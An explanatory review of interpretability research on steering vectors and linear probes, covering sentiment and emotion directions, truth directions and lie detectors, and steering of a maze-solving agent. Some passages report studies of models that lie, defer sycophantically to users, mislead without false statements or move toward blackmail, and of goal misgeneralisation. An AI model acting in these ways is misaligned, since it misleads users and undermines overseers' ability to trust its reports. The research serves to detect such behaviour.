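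The model seems to gather a phrase's sentiment at the comma, where it is available to later tokens, a pattern Tigges and colleagues call the summarization motif. The punctuation mattered more over longer distances. When the story continued immediately after each preference, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases, compared with 1.15 times when 22 tokens of irrelevant text came in between. OpenAI had noticed something similar in its 2017 LSTM, whose sentiment unit often changed sharply at the end of a sentence.

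In the real reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, almost half of the 38 points lost by removing it everywhere. The commas' share was only about a quarter when measured by the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", which shrank by 18% when the direction was removed at commas and by 71% when it was removed everywhere.

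### Is the direction sentiment?

The direction also applies beyond films. Clusters fitted to film adjectives also sorted adverbs describing how a traveller walked by sentiment, with up to 84% accuracy in a middle layer of the smallest GPT-2. At the first layer, the accuracy was no better than guessing. Tigges and colleagues doubt that they found one universal sentiment direction, and suspect that the one they found may be the main component shared by several narrower ones.

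Their experiments also measure only sentiment, so they don't test whether steering along the direction also changes other properties. It may, since in a 2026 experiment a single vector worked for four tasks, only one of which was negative sentiment.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the difference between positive and negative text a single direction captures. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. It wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including children and specialists. They then computed a mean-difference vector from all of these texts in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

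For new events, the average difference between the good and bad versions pointed almost the same way as this vector, with a cosine of at least 0.95. Individual pairs fitted it much less well, with the vector accounting for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference. Much of the rest probably comes from wording, since two sentences about different outcomes can't use all the same words. But some of it depended on tone, which Du and colleagues could identify from the remainder 11 to 36 percentage points more often than with shuffled labels. A single sentiment vector is a compromise between slightly different changes, like White's balanced smile vector, which averages the smiles of men and women.

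They also made steering vectors for tone and removed the part along the sentiment direction. GPT-4o judged blind comparisons between the outputs of a Llama model steered with these vectors and the comparison texts, and the steered outputs matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of them. The sentiment stayed right in 150 of 152 outputs. So tone can change while sentiment stays the same, at least in single sentences about simple events.

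### Emotion directions in larger models

Fear, anger and grief are all negative, so one sentiment axis can't tell them apart. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed separate vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic chat model. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. To get an emotion's vector, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, to reduce confounds.

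The largest axis of variation among the 171 vectors (26% of the total) ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and positions along it correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The next axis (15%) roughly separated calm emotions from intense ones. This supports the suspicion that a sentiment direction summarises several more specific directions.

One test varied only the dose in a cheerful message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, activations in the later layers moved further along the "terrified" vector. A direction that tracked only the sentiment of the words would not have shown this change.

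Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough on the usual scale to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the better a vector predicted the model's original preferences, the larger its effect when added (a correlation of 0.85). The vectors may work partly by changing how the model interprets the activity, since the model could read a description with "hostile" added as a hostile thing to do. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on behaviour such as blackmail, and stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

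Similar results have appeared in other models. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the work in Llama 3.1 8B and again found emotion vectors that responded to changed numbers and correlated with preferences. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, which gradually shifts the text between happiness and sadness or between anger and calm. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering moved the activations of all nine models in the expected direction. The shifts ranged from 16 to 7,591 at similar steering strengths, mainly because some models' activations are much more concentrated in a few directions. Raw shifts are therefore a poor way to compare how strongly models represent emotions.

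The vectors in Claude mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current phrase, rather than a lasting mood of the user or the model. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect such a mood, using dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe did well on held-out dialogues of the same kinds, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted to its training data.

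## Truth and falsehood in language models

A reader can judge the sentiment of a review from its words alone, but whether a statement is true depends on the world outside the text. Language models sometimes write falsehoods even though they give the right answer in another context. If a model's activations separated true statements from false ones regardless of what it wrote, a probe could detect such errors and a steering vector might correct them. From 2022 onwards, several groups found directions that seemed to separate statements in this way. It is harder to establish what those directions track, because on simple facts the truth, what the model represents as true and what most people believe nearly always agree.

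### Contrast-Consistent Search

Fitting a probe to labelled statements works only for questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

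1. Take a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the one between the two words.
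4. Fit a probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising the average of this loss:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

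If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the loss would be 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here that is 0.85, which means "yes".

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer to "no". CCS can therefore find a direction without identifying which end stands for "true". Burns and colleagues tested CCS using whichever end gave the higher accuracy, so the method couldn't score below 50%.

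Averaged over five models and ten collections of questions, CCS answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was meant for cases like this, in which a model's output gets worse but its activations still separate right answers from wrong ones, though this result comes from only one model.

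### Other properties with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach exactly zero loss by tracking any yes-no property of a question, even one unrelated to the correct answer. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the letter "z", and the reverse when it doesn't. The probe's "answer" is then whether the question contains a "z".

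The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can do this or that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt randomly included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's, though the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce an equally clear result.

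PCA and k-means made the same mistakes, and CCS's predictions were generally similar to PCA's. The results therefore probably depend mostly on the contrast pairs and little on the CCS loss. Once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, all three methods tend to find whatever else varies most. In the data that Burns and colleagues used, that was often whether the answer was correct.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a similar failure without planting anything. They paired simple statements about science and companies with their negations and ran CCS on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe had learned to detect negation. At one of these, it gave an average probability of 0.99 to statements without a "not" and 0.01 to statements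 with one. Subtracting the averages is meant to prevent this, but the probes behind these figures weren't linear, and a non-linear probe can use differences that remain when the averages match.

Their more basic objection is that logical consistency can't identify truth even in principle, because other properties pass the same test. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to one. Labels have a related weakness, because people can label only statements with settled answers, and those statements also tend to be easy to verify, socially acceptable and widely believed.

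Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. They imagine someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. This person makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but the forecasts aren't what the uncle believes, since he buys shares according to his own views. Following Harding, they propose that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy bears only on the first condition. They regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

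### Inference-Time Intervention

Steering can test whether a model uses a direction. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B and two models derived from it towards truthful answers. They intervened on attention heads, the parallel units of the attention step, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream.

For data they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the idea that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. They joined each question to several true and false answers, ran the resulting 5,918 pairs through the model, and fitted a separate linear probe to each head's output at the last token. Many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out pairs. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output x of each one to

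x' = x + ασθ

Here θ is the unit-length mean-difference direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. They set α to 15 and repeated the addition at every new token. Fifteen standard deviations is a very large shift for one head, but each head contributes only a small part of what reaches the residual stream.

The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. For Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, this score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such model, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose more, from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the models gave this answer more often as the steering strength α grew. Beyond a certain strength,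 the combined score also fell.

On the original LLaMA-7B, steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, less than the 49.5% that Li and colleagues got by putting solved examples in the prompt. Using both gave 51.4%. Steering hardly changed how often this model ranked the true answer first among several options (25.7% before, 25.9% after), so some of the improvement may come from the model writing more cautiously. Caution can't explain all of the effect, because the same vectors also raised multiple-choice accuracy on three other tests of knowledge, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

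### The Geometry of Truth

Answers to TruthfulQA differ in tone and caution as well as truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three LLaMA-2 models using much plainer sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

To find which tokens affected a model's judgment of truth, they first gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. The replacements affected its answer at the city's name, the end of the statement, including the full stop, and the last token of the prompt. The model apparently gathers information about the whole statement at the statement's end, much as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment at commas.

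Directions fitted at this point transferred between very different topics. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate at classifying statements about Spanish words as true or false. In the 13-billion model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along its opposite. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated along the same direction.

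A model trained to predict text might represent how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. Negated statements help rule this out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model ranks "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that stated no facts, and these probes did worse than guessing on some of the true-false data.

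For the steering test, they gave the model two correctly labelled statements about Spanish words, followed by a third for it to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction at the end of the third statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" with as much confidence as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mean-difference vector computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting the labels of false statements towards "TRUE" and 0.97 for shifting those of true statements towards "FALSE".

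This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, at least when labeling statements, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. The vector from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though its probe classified poorly. The test used Spanish statements without negation, and among these the true ones are nearly always the more probable ones (a correlation of 0.95).

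### Why a less accurate direction can steer better

Marks and Tegmark also fitted a linear probe to the same statements about cities using logistic regression, the standard method, and steered the 13-billion-parameter model with the probe's weights. The scores were only 0.33 and 0.52, although the probe classified the Spanish statements about as well as the mean-difference vector did. Li and colleagues also got better results from mean differences than from probe weights.

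The explanation Marks and Tegmark offer involves a second property whose direction isn't at right angles to truth. Suppose that a true statement adds (1,0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it, and that the second property adds or subtracts (1,1) regardless of truth. There are then four possible activations:

| | Second property present | Second property absent |
|---|---|---|
| True | (2,1) | (0,−1) |
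| False | (0,1) | (−2,−1) |

The activations for true statements average (1,0) and those for false statements average (−1,0), so the mean-difference vector is (2,0). It makes a poor probe because it gives the true activation (0,−1) and the false activation (0,1) the same score, 0. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1,−1), which separate true from false perfectly. The weights (1,−1) give 1 for both true activations and −1 for both false ones.

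Adding the mean-difference vector to the false activation (0,1) gives (2,1), the activation of a true statement with the same second property. Moving the false activation along the probe's weights instead, until the probe's reading rises from −1 to 1, adds (1,−1) and gives (1,0), an activation that no statement produces. If the later layers respond to the first number, the probe's vector also has only half the effect of the mean-difference vector. The probe reads truth accurately because its weights cancel out the second property, but adding those weights to an activation changes that property.

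In the 70-billion model the two methods were closer, and the probe's weights sometimes steered better.

### A second direction for negated statements

Many supervised probes also fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell. At the last layer, the rebuilt probe classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy, but its accuracy on negated versions of such facts was 41%, worse than guessing.

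Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions instead of one. They model an activation as

h = μ + τg + τpq

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q depends on negation: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, and among negated statements the false ones do.

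The direction from false to true is therefore g + q for affirmative statements and g − q for negated ones. The dot product of these two directions is |g|² − |q|². If g and q are equally long, the directions are at right angles, and a mean-difference vector from affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If q is longer, true negated statements score lower along that vector than false ones.

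This fits how the directions change from layer to layer. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Probes from layers 4 to 10 mislabelled nearly all negated statements, while probes from the middle layers labelled them correctly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models are more consistent across negation.

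Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama 3 8B from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and found the same structure in models from the Gemma and Llama 2 families. Adding statements with "and" and "or" revealed no third direction of comparable importance. They also tested a classifier based on g on replies from role-plays, such as one in which an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites. The classifier was right about 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The test used only 104 clear replies from one model, which one of the researchers sorted by hand.

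After Bürger and colleagues removed both g and q from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so there must also be some directions that work only for particular topics.

### What a truth direction tracks

A direction that separates true from false statements could track what is true, what the model holds true, or what people commonly say. Only some kinds of statement can distinguish these possibilities:

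| Statement | True | Held true by the model | Commonly said |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular myth that the model can correct | No | No | Yes |
| An obscure mistake that the model has learned | No | Yes | No |

Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from distinguishing truth from common belief. TruthfulQA contains many popular myths, so the probes that Li and colleagues fitted to it must track something besides popularity, though they could partly be tracking the careful tone of the true answers.

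The obscure mistakes are the hardest to study, because researchers need to know what the model holds true without relying on the direction they are testing. They also matter for detecting lies, since a model that repeats its own mistake isn't lying. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tunes models to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" is in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, so they weren't just predicting the model's output. But the model presumably knew these right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes track what is true or what the model holds true.

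In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why learning to predict text would produce a truth direction. In their training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so recognising a falsehood helped to predict what came next. A one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. A direction that forms this way might partly track whether a text is of a reliable kind, and so be sensitive to who is supposed to be speaking.

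### Newer models and deliberate lies

Findings from 2025 and 2026 conflict on how general these directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes transferred among tests of factual recall but transferred poorly to more specialised tasks, which suggests that each kind of task has its own direction.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Angles between probes can be misleading, because each activation had 8,192 numbers but the activations varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well they transferred,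 while a version that gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary accounted for 98%.

The same probes did little better than guessing on two kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.55 for both. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The first was sycophancy, tested by having the model answer a science question, then answer it again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different option. If the model switched to that option, the researchers counted the new answer as a lie. That label is debatable, because the model might have taken the user's opinion as evidence, in which case a probe for falsehood should not react. Probes for the other kinds of truth seem to work less well on sycophancy after a model is fine-tuned for chat. They scored 0.74 in the base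 versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that tracked factual truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked obedience would have scored close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probe tracked neither reliably.

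A probe trained on all the kinds of data at once did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But the probe could be combining several separate directions. If truth in science lay along (1,0) and truth in ethics along (0,1), a probe with weights (1,1) would classify both. Steering along the general direction also slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the specific directions increased it.

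*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) traces some failures of lie detection to a confound in the training data. If researchers fit a probe only to cases where the model follows an instruction to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the instruction calls for. When the instruction is to deceive and there are only two possible answers, it calls for the false one, so a probe that has learned to detect the prescribed answer ranks the false answer above the true one. In one such test, a probe fitted only to honest cases scored near 0 at the last layer, while one fitted to a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored 1.000. White used the same fix to separate smiling from gender in the smile vector.

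More varied data may not be enough to detect lies from models that learned to lie in training. *Did you lie* tests detectors on thirteen such models, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. The probes for the "Bob" models did better, perhaps because errors tied to one keyword leave more of the original model intact.

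The format of the text also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters whose views contradict the facts. It finds that truth probes fitted to bare statements, like those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, can perform poorly in conversations.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. An estate agent who answers a question about termites by truthfully praising the new roof may be deceiving the buyer, but a direction that perfectly tracked the truth of each sentence would not detect this.

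## Goals in a maze-solving agent

A network that acts, for instance by playing a game, has something like a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change such a goal by steering a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Subtracting one vector made the mouse ignore the cheese, and adding another drew it to a corner of the maze. The effects are clear, but it is doubtful that either vector stands for a goal.

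### A mouse drawn to the corner

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network picks actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Researchers call the resulting network a policy, because it gives a probability to each action in any situation.

Langosco and colleagues had trained this policy on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. These layers scan a picture with small filters, so each number they compute depends on only one patch of it. At every step, the policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps.

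The mouse was rewarded only for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese was nearly the same as going to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ran past it to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The cause is a confound like the one in White's smile vector, except that this one affected what the network itself learned.

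Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so the corner competed with the cheese as a goal but had not replaced it. Three distances together predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The most useful was the distance between the cheese and the corner. The other two were the distances from the decision square to the cheese, along the maze path and in a straight line.

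Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it, since straight-line distance shouldn't otherwise matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. The evidence is weak. Straight-line distance and walking distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Straight-line distance also had no effect or the opposite effect in four of the thirteen networks they compared, each trained with the cheese in a block of a different size.

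### Directions in earlier game-playing agents

Researchers had rarely looked for directions in such agents before. According to *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), only a few papers had focused on understanding agents trained by reinforcement learning. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, had highlighted the pixels that mattered most to an agent's decision. McGrath and colleagues later used probes to find chess concepts in AlphaZero.

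In the closest forerunner, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and buzzsaws. The team recorded activations from a few thousand frames and broke them down into a small number of directions that combine only by addition. Several of the directions corresponded to kinds of object, such as coins or buzzsaws.

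Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Buzzsaws ended 0.37% of its attempts before the edit and 12.76% after it, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them. Direction-finding in reinforcement learning therefore predates the maze work by at least three years. Mini and colleagues changed the activations rather than the weights.

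### The cheese vector

The maze team made its first steering vector in January 2023, described it online in March and published the paper in October. The recipe needs one maze and two pictures of it, with the mouse at its starting square in both. One picture contains the cheese and the other doesn't. About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid over the picture, which makes 32,768 numbers in all. The cheese vector c is the difference between the two activations:

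c = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)

The team then subtracted c from the activation at every step the mouse took:

h' = h − c

At the starting square this is trivial, because the subtraction turns h(cheese, start) into h(no cheese, start), and the policy has to act as if there were no cheese. When the mouse moves, the input image changes, and the algebra no longer guarantees that behavior.

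Suppose a toy network's activation at the start is (3,1) with the cheese and (1,1) without it, so the difference is c = (2,0). At a later square, the activation with the cheese is (4,5), and subtracting c gives (2,5). If the network would have produced (2,5) there without the cheese, subtracting c has the same effect as removing the cheese. If it would have produced (3,4), the subtraction has created an activation that may not match any picture, and nobody could know in advance how the remaining layers would respond.

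The network's convolutional design makes this result less surprising. At this depth, a pixel in the middle of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 positions in a channel, and a pixel in the top-left corner only 25. When the mouse is too far from the cheese for any activation to depend on both, and was also that far away at the start, c is exactly what the cheese contributes. Subtracting c then gives the activations the network would have had without the cheese, so the method is only really tested when the mouse is closer.

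Applying the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector wasn't merely damaging the network.

Mini and colleagues also compared the steered policy with the ordinary policy run in the same maze without cheese. In two of the three mazes they illustrate, the mouse behaved the same way in both cases. In the third it didn't, so "hiding the cheese" is a good but incomplete description of what the vector does.

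A cheese vector taken from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did almost nothing, although a vector for the urge to seek cheese should have made the mouse seek it more. Grietzer suggested that the vector means something like "there is cheese here". If so, subtracting it would hide the cheese, and adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected.

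In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner, who supervised the project, reports trying the method on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every network that ever detoured toward the cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the one trained with the cheese in a two-by-two block.

### The top-right vector

If steering could hide a goal, it might also strengthen one. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse headed for the top right more readily when an open path led into the corner. Turner therefore copied a maze, opened such a path in the copy, and subtracted the original's activation from the copy's, with the mouse at the start and at the same layer as before.

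In one maze the mouse normally stopped in a dead end well below the corner. After Turner added the vector, it reached the corner. The same vector also worked in a second maze. In a third, it made the mouse go up and then right, but not quite to the corner. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one of them it had none.

Turner also added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The team had thought the two changes might interfere with each other. The paper claims only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere, and it gives examples but no count.

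Changing the coefficient worked less well. In the maze with the dead end, adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding five or ten times the vector changed little more, and at twenty times the policy broke down and the mouse tended to go down or left. Like adding the cheese vector, subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner had no explanation for either failure.

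Grietzer's idea about the cheese vector may also explain this vector. The contrast pair differs in whether a certain place in the picture has an open path. If the vector represents the presence of that path, subtracting it from a maze whose corner is already walled off removes nothing.

One of Turner's results fits this reading. When a top-right vector from a tiny maze was added in a large maze, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. The game places small mazes in the centre of the picture and fills the rest with wall, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze is close to the middle of the picture. A vector that marks an open path at a fixed place in the picture would therefore lead the mouse to the middle of the large maze, whereas a vector for wanting to go to the top right should have led it to the top-right corner.

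### The algebraic value editing conjecture

These results led Turner to propose the much broader algebraic value editing conjecture. It holds that methods as simple as subtracting one activation from another can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. For example, a "niceness vector" might come from the difference between a model's activations on prompts that lead it to give nice replies and on prompts that lead it to give not-nice ones.

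Turner first put the probability that the method could quickly change what drives a language model's decisions at 60%. The estimate fell to 35% in early March 2023, after several other vectors had failed in the maze, and rose to 65% five days later, after new results and the discovery of related work. If such vectors also combined freely, five usable strengths for each of n vectors would give 5ⁿ settings for controlling the model.

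The maze results supported the modest expectation that vectors from simple contrast pairs could change behaviour without wrecking a network, and Turner and others soon tested that on GPT-2. The results don't support the analogy Turner used to explain the idea very well. He imagined recording a person's brain activity while they watch television, then again while they watch television and smell a donut. In his analogy, adding the difference to their brain activity at work would make them want donuts. The donut vector corresponds to the cheese vector, and adding the cheese vector had no effect.

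### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector changes thousands of numbers at once. To find out which mattered, the team moved the cheese around in a maze and looked at each of the 128 channels. In eleven, a patch of activity moved with the cheese. Channel 55 was a clear example, with positive values at the cheese and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

If these channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their values with those from a different maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tried this in 200 mazes. The swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, though the 11% shows that they also carry something else about the maze.

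The gap is smaller when measured over whole mazes. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze was random and by 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The gap may be smaller partly because most squares in a maze offer no real choice of route.

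The team also tried to send the mouse to a position of their choice by setting just one of the 32,768 activations, the one in channel 55 at that position, to +5.5. The mouse often went there, even past real cheese. But channel 55 normally has values of around 0.6 at the cheese, so the edit was about nine times the normal strength.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to each target square. A long path has more chances to go wrong, so they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves along it:

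P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of making the right move at each step was 0.647 after editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 after editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. The chance of making many right moves in a row is much lower. Over ten steps, a mouse with a probability of 0.647 at each step has a 1.3% chance of making no errors, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%.

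The averages also hide large differences between squares. Targets on the mouse's usual route to the top right were much easier to reach than those far from it. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese outside these eleven channels.

### Belief or goal

The paper describes the channels as representing a goal. A reader had already objected to this kind of language in the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the post in which the team first presented its results. The reader argued that channel 55 might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs about the maze but not its desire for cheese.

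Suppose that the pull of a square on the mouse is w × b, where b is the evidence that the square contains cheese and w is how strongly such evidence attracts the mouse. Then b is like a belief and w is like a desire. If there is only one piece of cheese, doubling either has the same effect on the mouse, so we can't tell from successful steering which one changed. The difference is that changing b affects the pull of only one square, while changing w would affect the pull of cheese anywhere in the maze.

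By this test, the interventions all changed something like b. The cheese vector stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares from its original position, and an edit to channel 55 attracts the mouse to one spot. In many mazes, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Mini and colleagues say in an appendix that subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese" at a location, which is hard to reconcile with calling the channels goal representations.

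The team replied that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that aren't motivations, and that a circuit pulling the mouse towards a target includes the part that represents the target's location. This is a reasonable definition, but it makes "changing the goal" a much weaker claim than it sounds. The team also replied that the channels seem to feed slightly different kinds of cheese-seeking, each active under slightly different conditions. Edits to channel 42, for instance, worked only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels merely supplied a location to a single cheese-seeking mechanism, they should be more interchangeable.

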